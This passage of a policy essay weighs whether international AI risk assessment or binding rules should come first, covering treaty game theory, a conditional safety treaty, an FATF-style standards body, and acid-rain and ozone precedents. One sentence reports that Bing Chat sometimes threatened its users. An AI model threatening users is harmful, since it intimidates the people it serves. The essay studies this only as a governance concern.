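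But a treaty does not have to wait for a natural threshold. Governments can pick a level of computation, partly for convenience, and hold one another to it. In these games, free riders faced no penalty except the catastrophe itself. Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that when uncertainty is too great for fear of catastrophe to deter free riding, countries need to enforce cooperation themselves, for instance with trade restrictions like those in the ozone treaty. That conclusion supports early binding rules at least as much as it supports more assessment.

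### When findings show who wins and who loses

More worryingly, in some economic models, learning more before deciding can make countries less likely to join an agreement. Kolstad and Ulph describe a 1998 model by Na and Shin in which three countries decide whether to join a pollution agreement. The countries know the total benefit at stake but not how it will be divided among them. All three join if they decide before they find out, but if they find out first, the agreement has two members or none, because a country that learns it has little to gain prefers to stay out.

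Kolstad and Ulph pointed out that full membership was possible in this result only because the model had just three countries. In that type of model, no more than three ever join. Their own model allows many identical countries, which are uncertain how much damage pollution does to every one of them. Learning the answer before joining increases the expected number of members but generally leaves the countries worse off overall.

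This odd result comes from free riding. In the model, a country gains 1 by polluting, and every country suffers some damage from each polluter. A stable agreement has just enough members to make cutting pollution worthwhile for them as a group, and any further country would rather stay outside. That takes two members if the damage is 0.5 per country, and ten if it is 0.1. So if countries learn that pollution is very harmful, they form a small agreement, even though that is when a large one would do the most good.

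With 20 countries and even odds between those two levels of damage, agreements have six members on average and a total expected gain of 14 if countries learn the damage before deciding whether to join. If they decide without learning it, they act on the average damage of 0.3. Only four join, but their expected gain is 20, because they also cut pollution in the cases where it matters most.

Later work suggests that this pessimism applies less generally. The economist Toshiyuki Fujita extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found that negotiating before or after learning made little difference. Fujita attributed the contrast to different assumptions about side payments, which one country makes to another in return for cooperation. Finus and Pintassilgo (2009), in *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning*, argued that the conditions under which learning does harm are "rather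 an exception than the rule". Dellink and Finus (2012), in *Uncertainty and climate treaties*, used a richer climate model with large differences between regions and reached much more positive conclusions about learning once regions could compensate one another.

### An example with two states

A small example shows how knowledge can both help and hurt. Suppose that states A and B host all the world's AI developers, and that a disaster would cost each state $12 billion. Each can take up to ten safety measures, at $1 billion apiece. The disaster will not happen if together they take enough measures.

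At first the two states know only that the number of measures needed is between 4 and 20, with every value equally likely. Each measure beyond the fourth lowers the risk by a sixteenth, which is worth 0.75 to each state and 1.5 to the pair, and costs 1. The two would do best taking all 20 measures together, but each would rather leave them to the other. Without an enforced deal, they take none and lose 12 each.

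If an assessment finds that the two states need exactly 12 measures between them, they can agree to take six each. Neither then has any reason to cheat, because skipping one measure would save it 1 and lose it 12. An agreement to take seven each would also hold if the assessment could only place the number between 10 and 14, since each measure would be worth 3 to each state. But a range of 5 to 19 would be too wide, because another measure would still be worth less to each state than it costs.

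Suppose the requirement is still 12 measures, but the disaster would hit only one of the two states, which would lose 24. Neither state knows which one is in danger, so each still expects to lose 12 on average and both accept the same deal. If a further assessment then finds that only A is in danger, B has nothing to gain from its six measures and refuses to take them. A can take only ten by itself, two short of the number needed. The disaster happens, although the two states could have prevented a loss of 24 by giving up 12 between them.

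The states could get around this in two ways. They could sign before they learn who is in danger, which works only if the treaty binds B afterwards. Or A could pay B 7 to take its six measures. B would then gain 1 overall, and A would spend 13 in total to avoid losing 24.

For AI, the harmful kind of knowledge may matter less than these models suggest, because governments already have much of it. They know that the United States and China have most of the computing power, but they know much less about who would suffer if things went wrong. Losing control of a very capable system would probably endanger every country, including the one that built it, so better evidence about that risk should mostly help states agree. Evidence about jobs or market power is more likely to divide them, because some gain from what others lose. A panel that hoped to help bring about a treaty might therefore do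 well to concentrate on shared dangers.

Side payments are harder to arrange. Ho and colleagues suggested that states could offer access to advanced AI or computing resources to countries that join a regime, but warned that sharing powerful systems could also spread dangerous capabilities. Such offers might attract countries with little AI of their own, but they would do much less to persuade the United States and China, which have the most advanced systems and whose participation matters most.

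## The case for binding rules first

Most people who want binding rules first also want someone to assess the risks of AI, but they don't think the rules should wait for the results. Some argue that a disaster could happen before the evidence arrives. Others argue that assessors cannot get good evidence until the law makes developers produce it, or that governments will use a study as an excuse to do nothing. These arguments support rather different rules, and a reader could accept one and reject the rest.

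### Acting before the evidence is in

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described an evidence dilemma in which governments have to choose between acting on too little science and perhaps acting too late. Supporters of early rules conclude that waiting is also a decision, and that it may be the worse one. Guterres argued along these lines at the launch of the preliminary report, where, according to the United Nations transcript, he warned that governments and the public will lose influence over AI if it keeps advancing without common rules.

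The risk of waiting for evidence depends on the kind of harm. If AI gradually reduces the demand for translators, governments can watch it happen and help the people affected. If AI helps someone start a pandemic, or people lose control of a very capable system, it may be too late to act. The Panel's members thought the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks might lead to catastrophe. But they also called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and suggested more realistic tests, better ways of examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring of systems after release. These would shorten the wait for evidence, though monitoring after release mostly detects harm that has already begun.

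Suppose, as a made-up example, that an assessment would take a year and there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous. If it is, there is a 5% chance that it will cause a $1 trillion disaster before the assessment is finished. Waiting then has an expected cost of $5 billion. If a rule that would prevent the disaster costs $2 billion a year, the government should adopt it now and repeal it if the assessors find no danger. Waiting would be better only if the chance of danger were below 4%.

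The government should wait, however, if it cannot repeal the rule. If the rule would stay in force for 20 years whatever the assessors found, there is a 90% chance that the money spent on it in the last 19 years would be wasted. This adds about $34 billion to the expected cost of acting now.

Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to act early, but governments also have reason to wait if they couldn't easily undo the rule. National governments can sometimes change course quickly. The US order that led Anthropic to switch off two of its models in June 2026 kept them off for only 18 days. Treaties are much harder to undo, so the argument from the evidence dilemma seems to support early international rules mainly when they include a review date or an easy way to relax them. The argument also depends on probabilities that nobody knows, and people who disagree about early rules often disagree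 about those probabilities too.

### The precautionary principle

In international law, the precautionary principle covers action under this kind of uncertainty. Its best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Where serious or irreversible damage threatens, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

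The declaration is not a treaty, and Principle 15 is about the environment. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that precaution has nevertheless become a general principle of international law, and that it now extends to any existential risk to humanity. They also interpret the right to life in human rights law as requiring states to take active steps against threats to life. From these two arguments, they conclude that states are already legally obliged to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists do not agree on how large that risk is.

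If Druzin and colleagues are right, a binding obligation has existed all along, and no assessment body could come before it. But they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. An obligation this general would also be little use to an inspector, since it contains no threshold, test or deadline. It might be more useful in court, or as an argument for opening negotiations.

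The standard objection is that precaution alone does not tell a government what to do. The strongest form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on those who create a risk and requires regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. Sunstein (2003) wrote in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that this version "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a government that applied the principle consistently would have to reject them all.

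AI is a good example of the problem. A government that held back new models might prevent some cyberattacks and some attempts to make weapons, but it might also hold back drug design, vaccine research and the early detection of breast cancer, all of which the Panel listed among AI's benefits. People would die if the government wrongly held models back, and also if it wrongly allowed them.

Principle 15 is less vulnerable to this objection because it rules out only one excuse for inaction and applies only to cost-effective measures. But a government can't tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some evidence of what it costs and what it prevents, and the Panel found little evidence of how well existing AI rules work. A government can reasonably conclude from Principle 15 that it should not wait for certainty, but it needs some other way to choose between registering models, limiting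 their size and banning them.

### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing information.

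Casper and colleagues proposed 15 goals for AI regulation. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and would protect whistleblowers. Developers would register their frontier systems, assess the risks, and pay for independent assessments. They would also document their security, computing use, and shutdown procedures, and report serious incidents. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. A government could adopt all of this without first deciding which risks are most serious. By their count, the EU had adopted nine of the 15 measures in full and five in part as of February 2025, while the UK and Canada had adopted only the institute.

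One reason to make these duties compulsory is that companies may otherwise avoid putting risks in writing. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a dangerous flaw creates a document that a court may later order the company to hand over. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about this, and they cite *Grimshaw v. Ford* (1981) as a case that Ford lost after discussing risks internally. Without a duty to document dangers, a careful company may do worse in court than one that never looked for them. An assessor who relies on voluntary disclosure may therefore ask for documents that don't exist.

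Casper and colleagues also argue that the evidence available without such rules is biased. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI web search assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. They can readily train a model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, while subtler prejudice persists in how it describes different groups. A good safety record can also mislead people about the risk of unprecedented failures. The space shuttle Challenger launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes contributed to the neglect of safety warnings.

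Casper and colleagues' historical examples are mainly about industries that wanted to avoid regulation. In the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, companies promoted biased science and said there was not enough evidence to act. To show how familiar this argument sounds, Casper and colleagues printed three unattributed quotations that are hard to tell apart. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper opposing action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill.

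This clever demonstration proves less than it seems to. Anyone who opposes a rule under uncertainty will say the evidence is weak, and sometimes it is. The historical examples all concern dangers that turned out to be real, so they cannot show how often a call for more evidence was justified.

One article the paper criticized was *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in 2024 by Bommasani and 16 others. It said that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues found its proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague to be useful. They also objected that five of the 17 authors had ties to industry that the article did not disclose.

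Bommasani's group has since listed its members' business interests and made more specific recommendations, which are much closer to those of its critics. The group wants governments to encourage testing before release, require the major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harm once systems are in use. It also wants legal protection for outside researchers who break a model's safeguards in good faith, since developers' terms of service often forbid this. The group accepts that tobacco and fossil fuel companies exploited uncertainty to delay regulation.

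Casper and colleagues would require independent risk assessments, whereas Bommasani's group would give developers incentives to test. Casper and colleagues also defend thresholds based on computation or cost for process rules, because at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. Bommasani's group warns against relying on such thresholds alone. But neither side thinks governments should wait for better evidence before they require more disclosure.

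This is probably the best argument for putting some binding rules first. Its main weakness for an international body is that the proposed duties are mostly owed to national authorities. The UN Panel would see only the redacted documents unless governments agreed to pass on the rest. A treaty requiring them to share evaluation results and incident reports would add something national laws do not provide.

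Disclosure rules also face the political objection that they will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that if this happens, it will be because the new information persuaded people. That is a fair answer, but companies that expect to lose the later argument over stricter rules will still have a reason to fight disclosure.

### Telling delay from preparation

A government that faces demands for AI rules can appear responsible by supporting a scientific panel while changing nothing. Journalists raised this worry at the launch of the preliminary report. According to the United Nations transcript, one asked how to stop the warning from becoming "another unenforced framework", and another asked what the co-chairs would do if governments and companies ignored them. Ressa answered that the Panel provides facts and governments decide what to do with them. Speaking for herself, she added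 that if governments fail to act, it will be up to citizens and the journalists who inform them. The Panel evidently cannot stop governments from using it as an excuse for inaction. Guterres at least tried to make that excuse harder to use, saying "We can no longer say we did not know", according to UN News.

Governments' motives are hard to judge, but preparation ought to look different from delay. Governments preparing to act would say in advance which findings would lead them to act and what they would do. They would set a date for the decision as well as for the report. In the meantime, they would adopt measures useful whatever the assessors find, such as incident reporting. Governments that answer each report by asking for another, and demand stronger proof each time, are probably delaying.

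For example, states might agree that if two national institutes find that a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, no state will allow its release until the developer has fixed the problem. Governments that expect such a model within two years and governments that doubt it will ever exist could both sign this, because they would need to agree only on what to do if it appears.

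The UN process does not do very well by these standards. It has a schedule, since the Panel's next annual report is due in time for the Dialogue in May 2027. But it does not tie particular findings to particular actions, and governments have not had to accept any duties while they wait.

Still, there are reasons to doubt that delay was the Panel's main purpose. A panel can only delay rules that governments would otherwise have adopted, and in 2025 they showed little sign of agreeing on a global AI treaty. If the Panel were a convenient substitute for rules, the US government would probably have welcomed it rather than opposed it. Treaties can also serve as excuses for delay, as the Council of Europe's AI convention may for the states that have signed but not ratified it.

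### A treaty that includes the assessor

The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would create the assessor and the obligation at the same time. National AI safety institutes would set a threshold of training computation and decide how to count it, and they could add other measures. Any developer training a model above the threshold would have to accept audits. The institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during development, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management.

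The developer could continue only if the institutes were convinced the model did not pose an unacceptable risk, whether from misuse, malfunction or loss of control. If they decided it did, the states in the treaty would have to make sure development paused. Cloud computing companies would report how much computation their customers used, and inspectors, perhaps from an international institution, would check data centres. Ideally the treaty would also cover military models, which the UN Panel cannot consider.

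This design is attractive because states could agree on who decides how dangerous AI is, and on what happens after that decision, without having to agree on the danger now. A government that thinks the risks are small should expect few pauses, so it should expect to lose little by joining. The institutes could also change the threshold without a new treaty, which would make mistakes in the rules easier to correct.

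However, the institutes would have to make judgements that the science does not yet support, because no existing test can certify a model as safe. A strict institute might pause every model above the threshold, while a lenient one might pause none. Depending on who bears the burden of proof, the same treaty could act as a moratorium or have almost no effect.

Researchers disagree about this burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that would make developers provide positive evidence of safety. Ideally, developers would show that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but Miotti and Wasil concede that nobody can currently do this. Luca Righetti instead assumes that governments will need proof of danger, and suggests designing tests that would clearly persuade them, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could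 create a biological weapon. States would have to choose between these approaches before signing, or leave the choice to institutes that might choose differently.

National loyalties would cause further trouble. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from its own country. American and Chinese officials would then each judge their own country's companies, and each side would have to trust the other's verdicts. An institute that could stop a project worth billions of dollars would also face much more political pressure than a panel that writes reports.

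Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, and that it may first require a change in how the public and policymakers see the risk. Because people may respond only to concrete harm, Scholefield and colleagues recommend setting up incident reporting now, partly to build support for a treaty later. So even these advocates of binding rules expect some assessment to come first.

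### Fixing the wrong threshold

Supporters of assessing first reply that negotiators who lack agreed measurements may write the wrong threshold into the treaty. For example, Scholefield and colleagues explain that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count only the computation used in a model's initial training, or also the computation developers use to improve the model and run it afterwards. Two states could accept a limit of 10²⁵ operations and then disagree about whether the same model exceeds it.

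A threshold also becomes less strict over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations when states signed the treaty would need about a tenth as many a little over three years later. A developer could then build an equally dangerous model without any audit. Miotti and Wasil would have states meet at least once a year to revise the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study the use of computation in regulation, think it may need revising every couple of months. Diplomats could hardly work that fast, which is a good reason to let technical institutes set the threshold.

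Setting the threshold too low would also be a problem. Under the lowest proposal, 10²¹ operations, institutes with few expert staff might spend most of their time auditing harmless models.

These are good reasons not to put a fixed number in a treaty, but much weaker reasons to avoid binding duties altogether, because some duties do not depend on measuring precisely what a model can do. Incident reporting requires a definition of an incident. Reporting large customers requires some threshold, but a poor one would mostly create extra paperwork for cloud companies. Scholefield and colleagues think governments could introduce security audits and these reporting duties fairly soon, while researchers work out the best threshold for a treaty.

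States could also combine the two approaches in a framework convention. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, note that such a convention can set precise duties where governments and scientists are ready for them and vaguer ones elsewhere. They suggest listing the planned protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each. States might first bind themselves to report incidents and share test results, which would give an assessment body better evidence. They could add limits on development once assessors had agreed on how to measure the risk.

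During those first years, though, the convention would give nobody the power to stop a dangerous model. Anyone who thinks a disaster is likely that soon would probably want a power to pause development from the start, even if the threshold for using it was poor.

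## The case against a global panel, and for a standards body instead

Supporters of a global panel and supporters of early binding rules mainly disagree about which should come first, but some critics want neither. They expect a panel to distort the science and make regulation they oppose more likely. Robert Trager, who researches AI governance at Oxford, helped write one of the 2025 proposals for the UN Panel, but he thinks the next step should be a body that sets safety standards, which governments could found without a treaty.

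### Consensus on unsettled science

Soon after the 2023 Bletchley summit, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American free-market think tank, attacked the idea of an "IPCC for AI" in *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*. The paper repeats critics' complaints that the climate panel's reports emphasise risks and play down uncertainty and good news, that its scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill the author teams with people who share their politics.

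These faults would probably do more damage in AI, where the evidence is less settled. Members of a panel that reports every year may feel obliged to announce agreement on unanswered questions. The UN Panel's members have mostly avoided this so far, leaving open how AI will affect whole economies and how much it helps people build biological weapons.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 22 experts, who saw the appeal of a body like the IPCC that would compare risk estimates from several independent groups. But they noted that governments with an interest in low estimates have been able to pressure the IPCC, and that its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI panel to face similar pressure, because developers have strong commercial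 and geopolitical reasons to play down the risks of their systems.

The two complaints disagree about which way the IPCC has erred, but both assume that interested parties can bias a consensus body. For AI, we think the pressure towards low risk estimates is stronger than the pressure towards high ones, because developers and their governments have so much money at stake.

Estimates can also come out too low without any pressure. Suppose five experts put the chance of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The highest figure they can all sign is "at least 1%", which a minister will probably remember as 1%. Their average is 9.6%. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion at 1% and $96 billion at the average. The UN Panel is exposed to this problem if its first report contains, as Maria Ressa put it, the minimum that all its members accept.

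According to Jackson and colleagues, many risk models are already closer to lower bounds because they cover only some of the ways things could go wrong. Such an estimate can still help a government decide which safeguard to pay for first, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

One remedy is to publish the disagreement. Workshop participants broadly favoured keeping several risk models built on different assumptions and comparing the results, as weather forecasters do. Readers can be more confident where the models agree, and can see which assumptions matter most where they differ. Models that give very different figures for the damage may still rank possible safeguards in the same order. In the example above, a report printing all five estimates with the reasons for each would avoid both false consensus and false reassurance.

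Defenders of the UN Panel can also point to its design. Governments do not approve its text line by line, a procedure that, as Oweke notes, has become harder at the IPCC as climate science has become more politicised. Governments also had little opportunity to stack the membership. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before the Secretary-General chose 40. The General Assembly then voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could abstain in protest at the Russian expert but could not remove the name.

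The members' promise to serve in a personal capacity is a weaker protection, because they still have employers and governments at home. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, Ukraine said the Russian expert's ties included managing a leading state-owned bank. One such member among 40 cannot insert a finding alone, but could keep one out if the report contains only what everyone accepts. Under a "broad consensus", the others could go ahead without that member's agreement.

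### Why the United States voted against the Panel

The US government objected mainly to the UN having any role in AI governance. Before the vote in February 2026, its representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She urged the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to regulate or stifle technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026), she also complained that the selection of members was not transparent, and offered US support for cooperation among "like-minded nations".

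The complaint about transparency has some merit. An outsider can read the eligibility rules and the list of members, but would struggle to tell why these 40 people were chosen over more than 2,500 others.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave a fuller account of the US position at an AI summit in New Delhi the same month. He said the administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. In his view, fear led countries to abandon nuclear power for decades, and he worried that the same would happen to AI. He wanted governance to be local, with rules for particular uses and sectors.

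Many developing countries evidently see their interests differently. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, told the Assembly that the bloc wanted comprehensive international frameworks that give developing countries a fair say, and regretted that anyone had called a vote.

The UN's envoy for digital technologies, Amandeep Singh Gill, had answered the charge of overreach the previous September. In NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*, he called it "a misrepresentation" to say that the UN was getting into the regulation of AI. He said regulation stays with sovereign states.

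Gill is right that the Panel cannot make rules or even recommend them. But the critics have reason to connect assessment with regulation, because many supporters want a panel in the hope that it will lead to agreements. The United States also has a commercial reason to care about the Panel's influence on other governments. Kratsios said that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms are outside the country. If a finding by the Panel persuaded India or Brazil to tighten its AI rules, American companies would be affected even if their own government ignored the report.

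The Competitive Enterprise Institute feared that a panel might end up approving frontier models before they reach the market. It saw a foundation for this in an agreement that Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, had negotiated with eight technology companies on testing their most advanced models before release. Three years later, neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel approves models. Political leaders have called for compulsory testing, but they would give that job to other institutions.

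The US objection may not extend to every form of cooperation. Lovelace opposed the Panel "as currently constituted", and the United States endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that the United States may support voluntary, nonbinding arrangements. Kratsios also announced an initiative to develop industry-led standards for AI agents. So the US government accepts standards, at least when industry writes them and no global body imposes them.

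### How the Financial Action Task Force puts pressure on states

In a *Foreign Affairs* essay published on 3 December, Trager (2026) argued that there is currently little hope of the United States and China agreeing on a binding treaty about the pace of AI development. He proposed an international organisation that would set AI safety standards, modelled on the bodies that do this for aviation, shipping and finance. The closest precedent is the finance body, the Financial Action Task Force, because it does not rest on a treaty as the aviation and shipping bodies do.

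The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force with just a short paragraph in its 1989 summit declaration. The task force's standards now cover the financing of terrorism as well as money laundering. It puts countries that fall short on a grey list or a black list, and requires its members to apply extra scrutiny to transactions involving blacklisted countries.

Banks apply most of the remaining pressure. A bank that mishandles a high-risk customer can face fines in the billions and lose the relationships it needs to clear payments in dollars. Suppose a bank earns $2 million a year in a listed country and sees a 0.5% annual chance of a $1 billion fine for a mistake there. The expected fine is $5 million a year, so the bank leaves even though nobody has ordered it to. When enough banks make this calculation, a grey-listed country faces higher costs and less investment, and a blacklisted one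 is largely outside the global financial system. The governments of listed countries then have a strong reason to change their laws.

Trager considers the task force highly effective at changing what states do. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

### A task force for AI

The AI body would also begin with a declaration by ministers or by leaders at a summit. Its members would then adopt standards together. Trager suggests that these standards ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and require states to make their companies accept monitoring and safety evaluations by third parties. States would also have to ensure that AI systems build their successors only under strict supervision, and that people can stop the process.

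The body would assess governments and leave companies to national regulators, so no foreign inspectors would enter their offices. To find out whether the United States requires companies to report AI incidents, for example, it could read American laws and executive orders. Foreign inspection is one of the hardest demands in any AI treaty, because a developer's competitors and its government's rivals would both like to see inside its laboratories.

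Members would enforce the standards through trade, as the task force does through banks. They could refuse AI products from companies whose supply chains run through poorly regulated countries, and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips, cloud computing or the most capable models. For example, the Netherlands could withhold the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and South Korea could withhold memory. According to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари*, a Bulgarian summary of the essay, countries that met the standards would get access to advanced models, computing power and trade agreements.

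Trager has held a version of this view for some time. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) proposed certifying whole jurisdictions and controlling exports of specialised hardware to uncertified ones. A state might have to apply the import and export rules itself to qualify, which would make it harder for a certified country to resell chips to an uncertified one.

He thinks governments could build the organisation within months and that it could revise its standards quickly after an incident. The task force adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Founding such a body by declaration can be fast, but the task force took much longer to put pressure on states. It issued its first recommendations in 1990 and did not publish a blacklist until 2000. An AI body could copy the method instead of inventing it, but it would still have to agree on standards,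 give countries time to legislate, and then assess those countries before it could credibly list any of them.

### Pressure on the United States and China

The task force works best on countries that depend on the world's financial centres more than the centres depend on them. In AI, the two countries whose conduct matters most also have most of the resources. According to Actualno, Trager would offer both countries permanent seats in a core group that decides by consensus, but would not exempt them from the rules.

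This would make joining more attractive, but consensus could protect the members that most need scrutiny. If the core group also decided on listings, China or the United States could block its own listing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American security think tank, argues that China has consistently taken the benefits of trade agreements while using its national power to prevent others from enforcing them. The US government already objects to authoritarian influence over the UN Panel, and would probably object to a Chinese seat with a veto for the same reason. President Trump rejected global rules at the Shenzhen summit in November, although Il Giornale's *Il freno d'emergenza dell'Ia* notes that he was open to "joint guardrails" with China soon afterwards.

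Trager thinks the body would be worth having even if both countries stayed out at first, because their companies would follow its standards to keep access to markets and supplies elsewhere. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr made a similar case in October. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises their proposal that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release.

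The large share of foreign users on American platforms suggests that this threat is real, though it depends on the countries acting together. Suppose a developer makes $6 billion a year in profit from the participating markets, and meeting their standards would cost it $3 billion. It should comply, but if countries that account for more than half of that profit drop the standards, it would do better to leave the remaining markets. It may also refuse from the start if it expects a safety delay to let a rival overtake it, since its lead could be worth far more than $3 billion. Governments that withhold chipmaking equipment from the United States would also have to consider how it might retaliate.

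### Whether the standards would be binding in effect

If a state wrote a standard from such a body into its own law, companies there would be legally bound to follow it, and domestic regulators and courts could enforce it. Trager's proposal could therefore produce binding rules for developers without creating legal duties between governments. A government could repeal its law without breaching a treaty, but it would risk losing trade.

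How much that risk constrains a government depends on how much it needs the other members. The task force is willing to criticise powerful countries publicly, which is encouraging. Jarvis (2026), in *US Should Close Gaps In Anti-Illicit Finance Work, Group Says*, reported on 1 December that the task force had found the American system "mature and highly capable" but with "longstanding gaps" in corporate transparency and in the regulation of businesses outside finance. But the gaps could hardly be longstanding if the pressure worked equally well on every country. An AI standard might be as hard to ignore as a treaty for a small country that depends on imported chips, but it would be closer to a recommendation for the United States or China, at least until most of their trading partners enforced it.

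### What evidence a standards body would need

The body could learn from statutes whether a country had adopted a standard, but not whether the standard worked or whether anyone obeyed it. This limitation matters little for a duty to report incidents, but a ban on models that pose serious biological risks requires a reliable test to identify those models, which researchers still lack. American and Chinese regulators could adopt the same wording and apply it very differently, and the body would need technical evidence to judge which of them had applied it wrongly.

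Trager and colleagues acknowledged this dependence in their 2023 proposal. They expected certification to become useful as international actors reached consensus on the risks of advanced AI and on minimum standards for it. A standards body would therefore need something like the UN Panel, or its own technical staff to do similar work. If it relied on the Panel, it would inherit any tendency of the Panel to understate risks. A standard that is too weak is harder to correct once countries have based laws on it and companies have built their procedures around it.

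Trager would get evidence about companies partly from agreements under which developers share information, and partly from the firms that rent out computing power. These firms could analyse activity on their systems and report breaches, much as banks report suspicious payments. If every member imposed the same duty, no provider would lose customers to a competitor that monitored them less. The members could eventually build a global registry of computing power.

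The comparison with banks is weaker here. A bank is normally separate from the customer it reports on, but some leading developers, including Google, run their own data centres and would be reporting on themselves. A provider may also know that a customer is training a very large model without knowing what the model can do. Trager accepts that his scheme could not match the checks used in nuclear arms control, and that it could not stop secret government programmes without chip tracking and on-site inspections. He sees it as groundwork for stricter measures and perhaps, later, for an organisation founded by treaty.

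## Whether earlier assessment bodies led to binding treaties

People who propose an assessment body for AI usually have climate change or the ozone layer in mind. In both cases, as with acid rain and nuclear testing, governments began international scientific work before they agreed on binding limits. The order alone is weak evidence that the assessments led to the treaties, because governments worried enough to sign a treaty were probably also worried enough to pay for a study first. Experts on these cases often disagree about whether the assessments changed what governments did.

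A binding limit here means a cut, cap or ban that states are legally required to obey, so a framework convention without one does not count.

### Acid rain

In the late 1960s, Swedish scientists argued that sulphur from other countries' chimneys was acidifying Scandinavian lakes. Those countries doubted that pollution travelled so far. To find out, the OECD ran a study from 1972 to 1977 in which eleven European countries measured sulphur and modelled its movement. The study found that large amounts crossed borders, and that in some countries more of the sulphur that fell came from abroad than from domestic sources. In 1977 the UN Economic Commission for Europe started a permanent monitoring programme, EMEP, which also included the Soviet bloc.

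Two years later, more than 30 governments signed a convention on air pollution that crosses borders. They promised to reduce it as far as possible but set no figures. A 1985 protocol set the first figure, requiring states to cut their sulphur emissions to 30% below the 1980 level by 1993.

The measurements settled the point that Scandinavia most needed to prove, but the UK, one of the largest sources, still did not sign the protocol. Politics explains much of why countries accepted limits when they did. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had called for East-West cooperation on the environment in 1975, and both blocs wanted an example of it. West Germany resisted firm limits until the early 1980s, when Germans became alarmed about damage to their own forests. The cut was also cheap for some of the countries that accepted it. France, for instance, was already replacing coal and oil with nuclear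 power.

Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, thinks the evidence on acid rain in 1979 was probably much weaker than the evidence on climate change in 1985, yet only acid rain led to a convention straight away. He attributes this to a group of influential governments that already wanted one.

Evidence seems to have mattered more for the later limits than for the first. A 1994 protocol replaced the uniform cut with a separate ceiling for each country, and negotiators based the ceilings partly on EMEP's data and on models of the amount of acid that soils and lakes could absorb.

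### Ozone: limits before proof

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Andersen and Sarma, 2002), the UN's own history, lists the steps that followed. In 1977 the UN Environment Programme adopted a plan of action, and a coordinating committee began to bring the research together. Governments set up a negotiating group in 1981. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which contained no limits on CFCs.

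If treaties come from growing evidence of danger, these negotiations should have faltered, because the official estimates of the danger were falling. Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, lists what the US National Academy of Sciences projected for ozone loss over about a century:

| Year of report | Projected ozone loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 15–18% |
| 1979 | 11–16% |
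| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1983 | 2–4% |

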